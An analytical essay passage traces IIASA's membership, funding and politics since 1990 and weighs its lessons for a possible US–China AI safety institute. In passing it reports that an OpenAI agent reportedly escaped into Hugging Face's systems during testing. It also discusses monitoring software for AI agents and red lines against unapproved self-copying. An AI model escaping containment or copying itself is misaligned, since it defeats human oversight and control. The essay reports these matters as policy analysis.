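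In 1986 the embassy took a more favourable view, arguing that withdrawing funds had been a useful "stick" and that the small concession of 1984 had encouraged Lee's reforms. It therefore recommended approving one year's grant and leaving later years open, to keep up the pressure. Lee did cite the threat to the institute's survival when he asked Moscow for better scientists, and other staff hinted that this argument had helped open Soviet databases to IIASA. This gives the embassy's view some support, although its diplomats had heard about the reforms mainly from Lee and Ayrault. Work on RAINS also began before Lee arrived, so good research did not depend on his reforms.

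Seven years of lobbying also did little to change the policy that had endangered the institute, because officials dropped their security fears only when the Soviet Union looked less dangerous. If the Cold War had lasted a few years longer, the American Academy would probably have left, as it had threatened to, and IIASA would have had to find another American member or go on without one.

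## Membership since 1990 and the strains of the 2020s

The end of the Cold War left IIASA without its original purpose just as the US government was returning. Its members could have closed it, but several had found other uses for it. The White House wanted help with climate policy, European negotiators were using RAINS, and the former communist countries needed economic advice. The 1991 research plan therefore concentrated on global change and economic transition.

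IIASA's *From Cold War bridge to global mediator* (2026), an essay for the institute's 54th anniversary, calls survival the institute's greatest success and attributes it to a shift in focus from the East-West divide to the North-South one. The institute had less choice in this than the essay suggests, because US funding depended on the new focus.

The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, but its seat at IIASA survived because the Soviet Academy of Sciences held it, rather than the government. According to IIASA, the Russian Academy of Sciences then took over the seat.

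### From Laxenburg to the Russian government

IIASA's work on economic transition had begun before the new plan, with a 1989 project in which Soviet and Western economists studied how the Soviet Union could reform its economy. Petr Aven, one of the Soviet economists at the institute in these years, joined Yegor Gaidar's reform government after the Soviet collapse and served in 1992 as Russia's minister for foreign economic relations.

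Aven's case is the most direct link between an office in Laxenburg and a government, but he probably did not owe his post to IIASA. He and Gaidar had already worked together in the 1980s at Gvishiani's research institute in Moscow. His time among Western economists may have influenced his work as a minister more than his appointment.

### New members and lost founders

China joined in 2002, according to IIASA's *China*. China's member organization is the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), a state agency that funds basic research. Grantome lists 16 members in about 2004, including the United States, Russia, China, Ukraine and Kazakhstan. IIASA's *Annual report 2022* (2023) lists 23, and the *Annual Report 2025* lists 19.

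The recent fall in membership was smaller than it looks. Brazil, Indonesia, Jordan and Mexico were no longer on the list by 2025, but Indonesia and Mexico had been only observers and Jordan a prospective member. The institute had also found a cheaper way to bring in poorer countries. Since 2022 a group of African research councils has shared one seat, and 18 countries now take part through it.

Of the founding countries, only the United States, Russia, Britain, Germany and Japan are still members, along with Slovakia, which was part of Czechoslovakia. France, Italy, Canada, Poland and Bulgaria have left. A 1971 draft rule required nine of the twelve founders to support a decision, which could no longer work with so few of them left. In 2022 the Council approved a thoroughly revised Charter.

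Israel and Iran, two of the newer members, went to war in June 2025. Both had a named representative on the Council at the end of that year, and IIASA (2026) still listed both as members in April 2026.

### Russia and Ukraine on one Council

Russia and Ukraine were both IIASA members when Russia began its full-scale invasion in February 2022. ALLEA, the federation of European academies, suspended the Russian and Belarusian academies on 4 March, eight days after the invasion began. Academia Europaea fully supported the decision (*ALLEA suspends the Russian and Belorussian Academies*, 2022).

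IIASA's Director General, Albert van Jaarsveld, took the opposite position. IIASA reported that he signed a letter in *Nature* urging the West to keep its scientific ties with Russia, except in work with any military implications. The letter warned that an institution that gives up its role as a neutral broker can never regain it. The institute also joined an Austrian scheme that gave displaced Ukrainian researchers short stays at universities and research institutes.

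Van Jaarsveld, the head of the institute, joined dozens of academics and business leaders in signing a second public message, which condemned the invasion and proposed terms for peace between the two member countries. Russian troops would leave, Ukraine would stay neutral, and no NATO troops would replace the Russians. In 1974, by contrast, the Council had thought even an informal summer meeting on the law of the sea too political.

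The Russian and Ukrainian academies both remained members. The annual reports for 2022 and 2025 list the same two Council members, Vladislav Panchenko for Russia and Olena Borodina for Ukraine. Borodina has also worked with an IIASA researcher on planning the reconstruction of Ukrainian agriculture, and IIASA lists other joint studies on the war's greenhouse gas emissions and its effect on forest fires. Dmitry Shchepashchenko, an IIASA forest researcher, contributed to the study of Ukrainian fires and has since published on peat fires in Russia. This work shows that the institute studies both countries, but it doesn't show that Russians and Ukrainians are working together.

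Contact with Russia itself has become limited. The table covers 2021 to 2025, and its figures come from the China page and IIASA's *Russian Federation* and *United States of America* pages.

| | Russia | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff from the country | 31 | 108 | 57 |
| Visits from the country to IIASA | 13 | 150 | 94 |
| Visits by IIASA staff to the country | 42 | 152 | 265 |
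| Summer students from the country | 6 | 55 | 21 |

Thirteen visits in five years is fewer than three a year, and some may have taken place before the invasion. The institute marked its fiftieth anniversary in 2022 with events in the United States, Iran, Israel and many other member countries, but its annual report describes none in Russia.

Russian scientists still work in Laxenburg. IIASA's *Gender equality report 2024* (2025) puts them at 5 percent of the scientific staff, or about 11 of 223 full-time posts. Chinese and American scientists each made up about 4 percent. But the Russian scientists are employed in Austria, so their presence does not show that institutes in Russia are taking part.

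### Does Russia still pay?

IIASA's accounts give only a total for all members' dues, so they do not show whether Russia and Ukraine paid in full and on time. Van Jaarsveld wrote that the war had direct financial consequences because both countries were members, and that the institute had absorbed the effects internally and through some new membership. At least one of the two therefore probably paid late, paid less or did not pay. The war gave Ukraine an obvious reason, and sanctions on Russian banks would have complicated a transfer from Moscow even if the Russian Academy wanted to make one.

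The totals are consistent with this but do not prove it. Dues rose slightly in 2022, but IIASA's *Self-assessment report* (2024) shows that they fell by €950,000 in 2023. In 2022 the institute also set aside €1.05 million in provisions for expected losses or costs, more than four times as much as the year before. The accounts do not explain the increase, but one possible reason is that the institute doubted it would collect some dues.

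### Why CERN acted differently

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, let its cooperation agreement with Russia expire on 30 November 2024, five months after its agreement with Belarus, and cut all relations with institutions in both countries. Russia was never a CERN member and took part under a five-year agreement that renewed automatically unless one party gave six months' written notice.

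IIASA had no such expiry date, so its Council would have had to remove a founding member, with China, India, Iran and Vietnam among those deciding. The Council can end a membership, as it did with France, but that vote was unanimous and France was not at war with any other member.

IIASA's wider membership probably protected the Russian seat more than its nongovernmental form did. ALLEA's members are also academies, yet it suspended the Russians within days. Its members are European, and most of their governments took the same side.

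The contrast with CERN is smaller in daily work. CERN cut ties with Russian institutions but kept working with Russian scientists who had other affiliations. IIASA kept the Russian Academy as a member, but much of its visible Russian presence now also consists of individuals employed in the West. Unlike the institutions CERN dropped, the Academy can resume visits whenever politics allows, without negotiating its return.

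### The American seat at a lower price

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered American agencies to withdraw from 66 international bodies, 31 belonging to the United Nations and 35 outside it. The full list, in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), includes the UN climate convention and the IPCC, whose reports draw on IIASA's climate scenarios, but not IIASA itself.

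IIASA's nongovernmental form may have helped again, because the review that produced the list was supposed to cover intergovernmental organisations. That doesn't fully explain its absence, since the list also includes the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which has charities as well as governments among its members. According to the memorandum, the review is continuing, so IIASA could still appear on a later list.

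The American government had meanwhile agreed to pay for five more years, but at a much lower rate. *Support for the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA)*, a page from HigherGov, a company that republishes federal spending data, shows an August 2025 award from the National Science Foundation, number 2526624. It provides $4,190,400 for five years of membership contributions, or about $840,000 a year. IIASA's report for 2025 confirms the five-year grant but does not give the amount. The previous award, also on HigherGov, provided $6,804,000 for 2022 to 2024, or about $2.27 million a year.

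Unless Washington adds money, its yearly contribution has therefore fallen by 63 percent. Even without adjusting for inflation, it is now less than both the $1 million a year in the founding plan and the $1.15 million that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences collected from private donors for 1983.

The description of the work also changed. The 2022 award listed all six of IIASA's research programmes, including those on climate and biodiversity. The 2025 text singles out systems analysis and economics and promises support for "American global leadership in science", but it does not mention climate. The omission was evidently deliberate, much as in 1986, when the Foundation dropped acid rain from a draft award. This time the climate research continues, because the money pays for membership in general.

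IIASA's pages are inconsistent about who holds the American membership. The annual report names the National Academy of Sciences. So does the National Academies' *U.S. Committee for the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA)*, which lists the National Science Foundation only as a sponsor. But the institute's page on the United States names the Foundation as the member. If that is correct, a federal agency now both pays the dues and holds the membership, and American scientists would find it harder to preserve U.S. membership as they did in 1982, when one academy replaced another.

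### China doubles its contribution

At a meeting in Beijing in December 2025, Dou Xiankang, the head of China's member organisation, told IIASA's Director General, Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, that China would upgrade its membership from 2026. According to IIASA's annual report, this doubles China's contribution.

In return, China wants more say in the institute's governance. NSFC's *President Dou Xiankang Meets with Director General of IIASA* (2025) reports that Dou expected "greater decision-making influence". IIASA's *Strengthening strategic cooperation with Chinese partners*, which adapts the Chinese article, leaves out that phrase but says that Schellnhuber strongly supported a larger role for China in governance.

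According to the American award, made four months earlier, IIASA planned to enhance "U.S. impact on IIASA governance". The institute has thus offered more influence to both countries, one of which is paying more and the other much less. At the end of 2025 the Council had a Japanese chair and two vice chairs, one American and one from the African group. If China asks for one of these posts, the institute may struggle to satisfy both China and the United States.

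IIASA does not give the size of China's contribution, but its totals imply that the average member paid about €470,000 in 2025. Even if China paid only the average, doubling its contribution would bring it to about €940,000, more than the American award provides in a year. China will therefore very probably pay more than the United States from 2026. The increase is much less likely to replace everything the institute lost. Dues fell by €2.5 million in 2025, so doubling would make up the loss only if China had already been paying €2.5 million, more than a quarter of the total.

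### More income, but less of it free

The cut in the American contribution explains about half of the fall in dues, if the new rate applied from 2025. The institute's total income still rose, because its researchers won more contracts and grants.

| Year | Members' dues (million euros) | Contracts and grants (million euros) | Total income (million euros) | Dues as a share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
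| 2021 | 10.9 | 11.4 | 22.8 | 48% |
| 2022 | 11.1 | 12.9 | 24.4 | 46% |
| 2023 | 10.2 | 15.1 | 25.9 | 39% |
| 2024 | 11.4 | 19.2 | 31.7 | 36% |
| 2025 | 8.9 | 23.7 | 33.2 | 27% |

An institute can have record income and still be short of money, because a grant for a study of Europe's forests has to pay for that study. Governance, administration and scientific services cost €7.8 million in 2025. If the dues had covered all of this, they would have left €1.1 million for research of the Council's own choosing, compared with €3.2 million the year before. (Grants usually contribute something to such costs, so the real amounts were probably higher.)

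IIASA lost €2.3 million in 2024 and €0.4 million in 2025. Its employees made temporary "individual cost-saving contributions" and used up saved leave, and Japan paid extra. The institute still had 470 staff of 61 nationalities in 2025, equivalent to about 362 full-time posts, and more than 3,000 people applied for 30 vacancies.

Contracts also bring in sponsors whom the founders would have found awkward. The funders for 2025 include the United States Navy's overseas science office, called the Office of Naval Research Global, and Beihang University, which has close ties to China's military industry. The report does not identify the work that either funded, which may be wholly civilian. Outside money of all kinds now makes up 71 percent of the budget, whereas Raiffa remembered a feeling that money for a member's favourite projects should stay below a quarter.

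### A few large payers

In the 1970s, losing either superpower would have removed about a third of IIASA's budget. If the United States left now, the institute would lose only about 2 percent of its income. Yet an American reduction worth about 4 percent contributed to a year of cost-cutting, because it came out of membership dues, the part of the budget the Council can spend as it likes. A broad membership protects the institute from bankruptcy better than it protects this discretionary money.

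The Chinese increase relieves the shortage but makes the institute more dependent on Beijing. Washington may also become less willing to pay if it sees IIASA as a Chinese project, much as Reagan's officials thought it mainly served the Soviets. The institute's managers ranked disruption from outside political and financial decisions as their greatest risk in both 2022 and 2025.

Private donations are one way for IIASA to depend less on governments. In November 2026 the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity, committed A$9 million to start a climate research initiative at IIASA on eliminating fossil fuel emissions. That is worth more than the whole five-year American award, but the money is for that research and cannot replace dues.

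## What the precedent shows about AI safety research

In 2024 Anthony De Luca-Baratta, an intern at the Center for the National Interest, a foreign policy think tank in Washington, proposed that the United States and China copy IIASA. In *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?*, published in The National Interest, he called for an International AI Safety Institute jointly funded by the two governments and staffed by leading researchers from around the world. As a fallback, he suggested that each government fund safety research at home and that the two sides hold an annual conference.

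De Luca-Baratta pointed out that in 1972, the year IIASA was founded, Nixon signed two arms control agreements with Moscow while fighting its ally North Vietnam. Rivals therefore don't have to settle their main quarrels before they cooperate. IIASA's history supports this, since its negotiators carried on after the invasion of Czechoslovakia. But he also assumes in his plan that AI safety research is mostly public and requires little trust, and that an institute for it would contain little worth stealing.

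### Published papers and private models

According to De Luca-Baratta, most research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, appears in scientific journals and is neither classified nor proprietary. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Ben Bucknall of Oxford University and 21 co-authors, reports that American and Chinese scientists collaborate on AI more than scientists from any other two countries. In 2017 China overtook Britain as American researchers' most frequent foreign partner in AI safety. But most American AI safety papers have no foreign co-author.

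Published papers are also only part of the research. A scientist who wants to know whether a model will deceive the people monitoring it needs access to the model, and companies own the most capable ones. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), deputy director of a centre for security studies at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. Companies, universities and specialised safety groups have much of the knowledge about the most advanced systems, while governments have the authority to make policy and manage crises.

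A joint institute could still study open-weight models, which anyone can download. Xiao writes that the Chinese ones have come close enough to the American frontier to shock Silicon Valley. The institute would therefore have capable systems to study, but it would not have access to unreleased models, which probably worry governments most.

De Luca-Baratta thinks that a narrow focus on technical research would minimize the need for trust. At IIASA, the research itself required little trust, since a model of a forest pest revealed no secrets, but running the institute required more. The Soviet government had to let an American choose among its scientists, and the US government had to believe that it was not simply training an enemy's planners. By 1982 the US government no longer believed this, and it stopped paying its dues even though the research was harmless.

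He argues that espionage never became a major problem at IIASA because the institute did no secret research. The public record supports his view that theft caused no major losses. But suspicion did more damage than theft, because the Belozerov affair gave Reagan a reason to stop funding the institute.

Suspicion between the United States and China over AI is already high. Before a summit in September 2026, Asia Times (2026) reported that protecting intellectual property would be near the top of the agenda. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3, according to Xiao, people in Washington argued over whether Chinese firms had "distilled" American models, meaning they had trained their own models on the American models' answers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested sanctions. Meanwhile, China's national vulnerability database listed what it described as a backdoor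 in Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, and the Chinese company Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude.

### Safety research that makes AI stronger

Even IIASA's civilian mathematics could be useful to an army. AI safety research has a more direct form of this problem, called capability spillover, because the same work can make a system both safer and more powerful.

The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and its developers train it to produce answers that get higher ratings. The method makes a model less likely to give harmful answers, but it also makes the model more useful. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) adds that it works for any values, so a developer could as easily train a model to follow Communist Party ideology as to respect freedom and equality. (RAND also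 wrote the preliminary study for IIASA in 1967.)

RAND gives two less obvious examples. A test of how well a model can help with cyberattacks can also help to train the model for them. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. These designs were no safer, but they helped developers with fewer chips, including Chinese developers under American export controls.

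Suppose one country can use 100 units of computing power to train a model and its rival can use 40, and that a model capable of planning a serious cyberattack takes 45. A joint safety project then finds a trick that makes training 25 percent more efficient. The leader's 100 units are now equivalent to 125, and the rival's 40 are equivalent to 50. The leader keeps its 2.5 to 1 advantage, but both countries can now train the dangerous model.

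If the leader had already found the trick and kept it secret, its 100 units would have been doing the work of 125. Sharing the trick would then help only the rival, and the leader's advantage would fall from about 3.1:1 to 2.5:1. A government might accept one of these outcomes and refuse the other, so it needs to know in advance what its own companies have found, though it may not know.

Chinese researchers would probably discover most such tricks anyway. RAND accepts that there is truth in this objection, but replies that even a lead of a few months could matter if progress at the leading companies becomes much faster. This is a reasonable answer for a trick that makes training cheaper, but a much weaker one for a method that mainly prevents accidents, because Americans would gain little from a few more months of accidents in China.

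### Four areas of safety research

Safety research is too varied for a single verdict on spillover. Bucknall and colleagues therefore take four areas in which people have proposed or begun international work, and ask the same questions about each:

- Would the work advance the most powerful AI systems anywhere?
- Would it help a rival to catch up?
- Would it reveal other secrets, such as the weak points of a country's power grid?
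- Would it give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software?

| Area | Example of joint work | Main danger | How hard for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about a data centre's chips and security | Less hard |
| Protocols | Agreeing on a definition of an AI incident | A country promotes standards that favour its own companies | Less hard |
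| Infrastructure | Sharing a computer cluster | A partner uses it to build something harmful, or tampers with it | Harder |
| Evaluations | Measuring the most that a model can do | The methods for testing a model also improve it | Harder |

Verification suits cooperation between rivals because it checks a claim that somebody has already made. Confirming that a company trained its model on a dataset it has already named need not reveal anything new, whereas finding out what data it used would. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory with certified sensors of an agreed resolution, so that observers could see only what the treaty allowed.

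A partner could still build a hidden flaw into a verification method and use it later to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these methods in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

Sharing evaluation methods can also help a rival improve its models. Researchers found that models did much better on many tasks when told to "think step by step". Testers need to know such tricks, because a test without them may miss what a model can do. But some developers have also put the same words into their products. Joint tests for false or biased answers would give away little, however, and Bucknall and colleagues do not say that rivals should avoid evaluations or infrastructure altogether.

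They judge each area by reasoning through the dangers, because there have been too few joint projects between rivals to judge from past failures. They deliberately leave out the benefits, so an area can be rated suitable because it is harmless, even if it is not especially useful.

RAND is more cautious and recommends avoiding technical matters and discussing risk management, incident reporting and "red lines", meaning abilities or behaviour in a system that should cause alarm. It thinks the United States could learn from China about incident reporting, because all three of China's existing AI regulations required some form of it.

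Its historical example is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States shared the idea with the Soviet Union. Earlier contact between the two countries' experts made this easier, and RAND thinks the lack of such contact hindered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan. American officials also worried that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. States might likewise be more tempted to put an AI system into a weapon if it were easier to control.

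Both analyses favour common rules for reporting incidents, but regulators and diplomats could write those at ordinary meetings, without a research institute. Verification might need one, because researchers have to invent the methods, test them and try to cheat them. It is also the area most like RAINS, the acid rain model that both blocs trusted partly because their own officials could run it. Bucknall and colleagues similarly argue that countries would be more likely to trust and use a method they had developed together. An AI version of IIASA, if there is a good case for one, should probably start with verification.

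### The broken cipher

A list of safe subjects can go out of date. Bucknall and colleagues note that precautions that seem sufficient before a technology becomes sensitive may not be sufficient afterwards. They give early nuclear research and the AI of the early 2000s as examples.

Cryptography, the science of codes, could provide another. Academic cryptographers normally publish their methods so that others can try to break them, but publishing a quick way to break a code that banks rely on would be dangerous.

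A joint institute could easily run into this problem. Suppose its researchers want to test whether a new model can break a widely used encryption method. They can publish the result if the model fails, but if it succeeds, researchers from both superpowers will know how to break the encryption. An American company can keep such a finding from Beijing by limiting who sees it. The institute could do so only by excluding its Chinese staff, which would largely end the collaboration it was set up for.

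IIASA's rule against secrets gives no guidance on handling dangerous discoveries. It kept existing secrets out, and IIASA's research on subjects such as forests was unlikely to create new ones. An AI institute would also need a rule for dangerous discoveries, agreed before anyone made one. For example, the rule could require the Director to tell all member countries and the makers of the affected software on the same day, and to publish the discovery once the makers had fixed the problem.

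### What has changed since 1972

IIASA's founders could avoid strategic subjects because they had many others to choose from, but an AI safety institute would have only one subject, which is itself strategic. Xiao writes that in June 2026 the Trump administration issued an executive order and a memorandum that placed AI safety and security firmly within national security. An institute could avoid weapons and cyberattacks, but these are part of what makes AI dangerous. IIASA gave up much less by leaving out submarines, because energy and acid rain were worth studying anyway.

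Experts would also be harder to recruit now. Raiffa could recruit a professor on leave, who could do most of his work with what he already knew. An AI researcher who left a company for two years would lose access to its models and most of its computing power, and would probably have signed an agreement not to discuss them. Pay would also be a problem, because AI companies pay far more than universities, and IIASA already needed the National Science Foundation to top up some American salaries.

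IIASA's founders accepted that the Soviets would mostly be learning from the Americans. Learning from the Americans would also be China's most obvious reason for joining an institute today, but Washington restricts the sale of advanced chips to keep its lead, and its most obvious reason for staying out would be to avoid helping China catch up. However, Chinese scientists who were building models close to the American ones would be harder to accuse of giving too little in return, as Reagan's officials accused the Soviets of doing.

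The superpowers also have a more urgent reason to cooperate than in 1972, when neither thought that a badly run Soviet factory would harm Americans. An AI system that goes wrong in one country can do damage in another within minutes. Xiao mentions an OpenAI agent that, during testing, reportedly escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain it.

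Time may be the biggest difference. Almost six years passed between Bundy's appointment in December 1966 and the signing of the Charter. If negotiators had started on an AI institute at the beginning of 2021 and taken as long, they would be signing about now, with a plan begun before ChatGPT was released. If they started at the American-Chinese summit of May 2026, they would finish in early 2032.

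Negotiations over an AI institute might be faster than the six years it took to found IIASA. Much of that time went to disputes over East Germany, the choice of a site, a change of US president and arguments over wording, and little of it to science. But Taiwan could cause a dispute like the one over East Germany, because it makes most of the world's most advanced chips and Beijing does not accept it as a state. De Luca-Baratta's weaker plan, with separate grants and a yearly conference, would avoid much of this and could begin within a year.

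### Contacts without an institute

Part of that weaker plan already exists. In *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026), Yaqi Li, a recent graduate in international relations, argues that research contacts between the two countries grew while official cooperation collapsed. Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI safety within hours of taking office in January 2025, but unofficial talks between experts continued and new ones started.

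The oldest channel that Li describes links the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, with Tsinghua University. It began in October 2019 and has held twelve rounds, with nearly 40 experts taking part. Its main product is a glossary that gives American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. A similar glossary might have helped IIASA's founders, who spent nine months on the phrase "modern societies".

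Another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, has brought leading scientists together five times since October 2023. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, they agreed on five red lines, including that AI systems should not copy themselves without human approval and should not help develop weapons. In 2025, after a conference in Singapore, 88 people from 11 countries signed a list of priorities for safety research.

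Li thinks these contacts survived because they never depended on governments. Private foundations pay for them, including Minderoo, the Australian charity that also supports climate research at IIASA. American-Chinese cooperation on climate depended on presidents, and it shrank when Trump withdrew his support. IIASA's experience in the 1980s only partly fits this explanation. Private money kept the American seat but never paid the full dues, and an institute costs much more to rescue than a few meetings a year.

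Xiao is less positive, writing that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer opportunities to meet directly and that some worry that taking part in a discussion could make later travel harder. Xiao is deputy director of the centre that runs the Chinese side of the Brookings dialogue, and so has little reason to understate how well such contacts are going. The two accounts may both be true, because Li counts organised dialogues and joint statements, which involve the same few hundred people at most, while Xiao describes conditions for researchers in general. The figures on joint papers in Bucknall and colleagues cannot settle the question, because they leave out 2023 and 2024 as incomplete.

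Even by Li's account, the contacts rarely influence policy. The Americans who attend these dialogues mostly belong to different circles from those who brief Congress on AI, and there is no procedure for adopting the glossary's definitions into official standards. McDonald found the same weakness at IIASA, where little of what individuals learned seems to have reached policymakers. Creating a joint institute would therefore not be enough to solve this problem.

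The contacts also mostly produce statements and definitions. IIASA's best results, such as RAINS, took years of shared work on the same data and code. Scientists who meet for three days can agree that a method for checking training runs would be useful, but they cannot build one in that time.

### The official dialogue since May 2026

The United States and China held one official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and then none for more than two years. In November 2024 their presidents did agree that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

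The United States was interested in talks partly as a way to learn about China's AI. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported former officials' view that safety talks would show Washington where China was advancing and where it was vulnerable. Learning about a rival is a normal reason for diplomacy, and it may help win over sceptics in Washington, but it also resembles what Reagan's officials accused the Soviets of doing at IIASA in Laxenburg.

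The talks began in New York in September, just before Xi's visit to Washington. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led them, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that they took place within the two countries' regular trade negotiations. The officials discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026).

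Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) reports that the Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The governments then said, in separate statements with almost the same content, that they would hold another exchange of views by November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The Chinese text refers to an "AI Dialogue" and the American one to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", because Trump dislikes the word AI. The negotiators of IIASA's Charter might have saved months if each side could have used its own terms.

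Bessent said in November that the channel would let either country promptly warn the other of a serious incident, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). As of 17 November, the next round of talks had not yet taken place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

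The channel is close to what RAND had recommended. It reveals little technology, and both countries gain if a warning stops an accident from looking like an attack. But neither government's statement mentions joint research. That omission need not mean much, since Johnson and Kosygin also spoke only briefly about IIASA at Glassboro. However, Bundy was already travelling between capitals with a plan for an institute, and no official in either country is known to be doing this for AI.

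Trade negotiators are also an odd choice to start a scientific project. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, their meetings are a relatively frequent and stable channel between the two governments, and the AI talks will probably lean towards export controls and the regulation of models. Gvishiani had kept IIASA away from his own Foreign Ministry so that politics would not interfere. An AI dialogue inside the trade talks could stop whenever the two countries quarrel over tariffs.

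### IIASA's rules applied to an imagined institute

The following institute is hypothetical, with members and sums of money invented to show how IIASA's rules would work for AI. It has twelve members: the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, China, India, Singapore, Brazil and South Africa. Its offices are in Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China and has hosted talks between their scientists.

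Each country would join an AI safety institute through a scientific body, as at IIASA. The National Academy of Sciences could hold the American seat, and the National Natural Science Foundation of China, which already represents China at IIASA, could hold the Chinese one. Taiwan could perhaps join later through an academy, without anyone recognising it as a state. APEC, a forum of Pacific countries, similarly includes Taiwan by calling its members "economies".

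If its members were academies, the institute would be easier to found but might lack the knowledge it needs, because an academy cannot order a company to share a model or lend a researcher. IIASA's members often had little influence over their own governments, and the academies would have little over the companies as well. The institute could give companies a separate advisory board, as IIASA did in the 1980s, and let them send staff on secondment. Giving them votes on the Council, however, would let them help choose the methods by which they are inspected.

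If the Council adopted the rule in IIASA's draft Charter, under which nine of the twelve founders must support a decision and any four can block it, China could not be sure of blocking a decision. The split would be the same as in 1972, with the United States and six allies on one side and five countries on the other. But in 1972 the Soviet Union could count on the other four Eastern votes, while China could not count on India, its rival in Asia, or on Singapore. If those two voted with the United States and its allies, that side would have exactly the nine votes it needed.

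China would therefore probably ask for a rule that names the two superpowers and requires both to agree. This rule is simpler, but it would let either country stop the institute's work on its own. The Council could limit the damage by applying the veto only to the budget, new members and the yearly list of research subjects. The Director would still hire the staff, and researchers would publish under their own names, except when they had found something dangerous.

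**Topics.** The Council would have to combine IIASA's ban on military and secret work with the newer advice on AI. It might decide on five proposals like this:

| Proposed project | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A method for proving how much computing power a training run used | Accept | The institute can test it on its own machines |
| A common form for reporting AI incidents | Accept | Each side contributes what it already knows |
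| Tests of software that monitors AI agents, using open-weight models | Accept after debate | Nobody has to share a private model, but better control could also help armies |
| Tests of whether a model can break into a power grid | Reject | The researchers would need to know how real grids are protected |
| A large computer cluster open to all members | Postpone | A member could use it to train a powerful model of its own |

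Whether the institute would be worth having depends most on the project on monitoring software. It addresses the danger that people lose control of an AI system, which is as central to AI safety as any subject. Bucknall and colleagues think that jointly testing such controls would avoid many of the risks of testing the models themselves. RAND's worry that better safety controls could help a rival develop AI faster counts against the project. If the Council rejected this project too, the institute would be left with forms and measuring methods, which are useful but would not attract many leading scientists.

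The table shows what an institute with a budget of $60 million a year would receive if the American government stopped paying while everyone else continued. Under IIASA's original plan, each superpower would pay a third, or $20 million, and the other ten members would pay $2 million each. Under De Luca-Baratta's plan, the two superpowers would pay for everything, or $30 million each if they split it equally. The middle row assumes that private donors cover 57 percent of the American dues, as they did in 1983.

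| American dues | Income with twelve members | Income with two members |
|---|---|---|
| Paid in full | $60.0 million | $60.0 million |
| 57 percent, from donors | $51.4 million | $47.1 million |
| Nothing | $40.0 million | $30.0 million |

If China cut its own dues to 57 percent, matching the donors, the twelve-member institute would receive $42.8 million and the two-member one $34.2 million. Both could survive for a while, but only by dropping projects.

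However, donors might not be free to help. In 1982 the Reagan administration promised not to obstruct the search for a new American member, but a future one could impose sanctions on the Chinese member. American foundations and academies would then risk breaking the law by funding the institute. The administration could also refuse export licences for the institute's chips, which donors could not replace.

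IIASA had twelve members, so the remaining ten could at least keep it open until American policy changed, and lobby Washington in the meantime as the Austrians did. If the United States withdrew from an institute it shared only with China, China would be the only funder left, and American scientists would find it very hard to stay.
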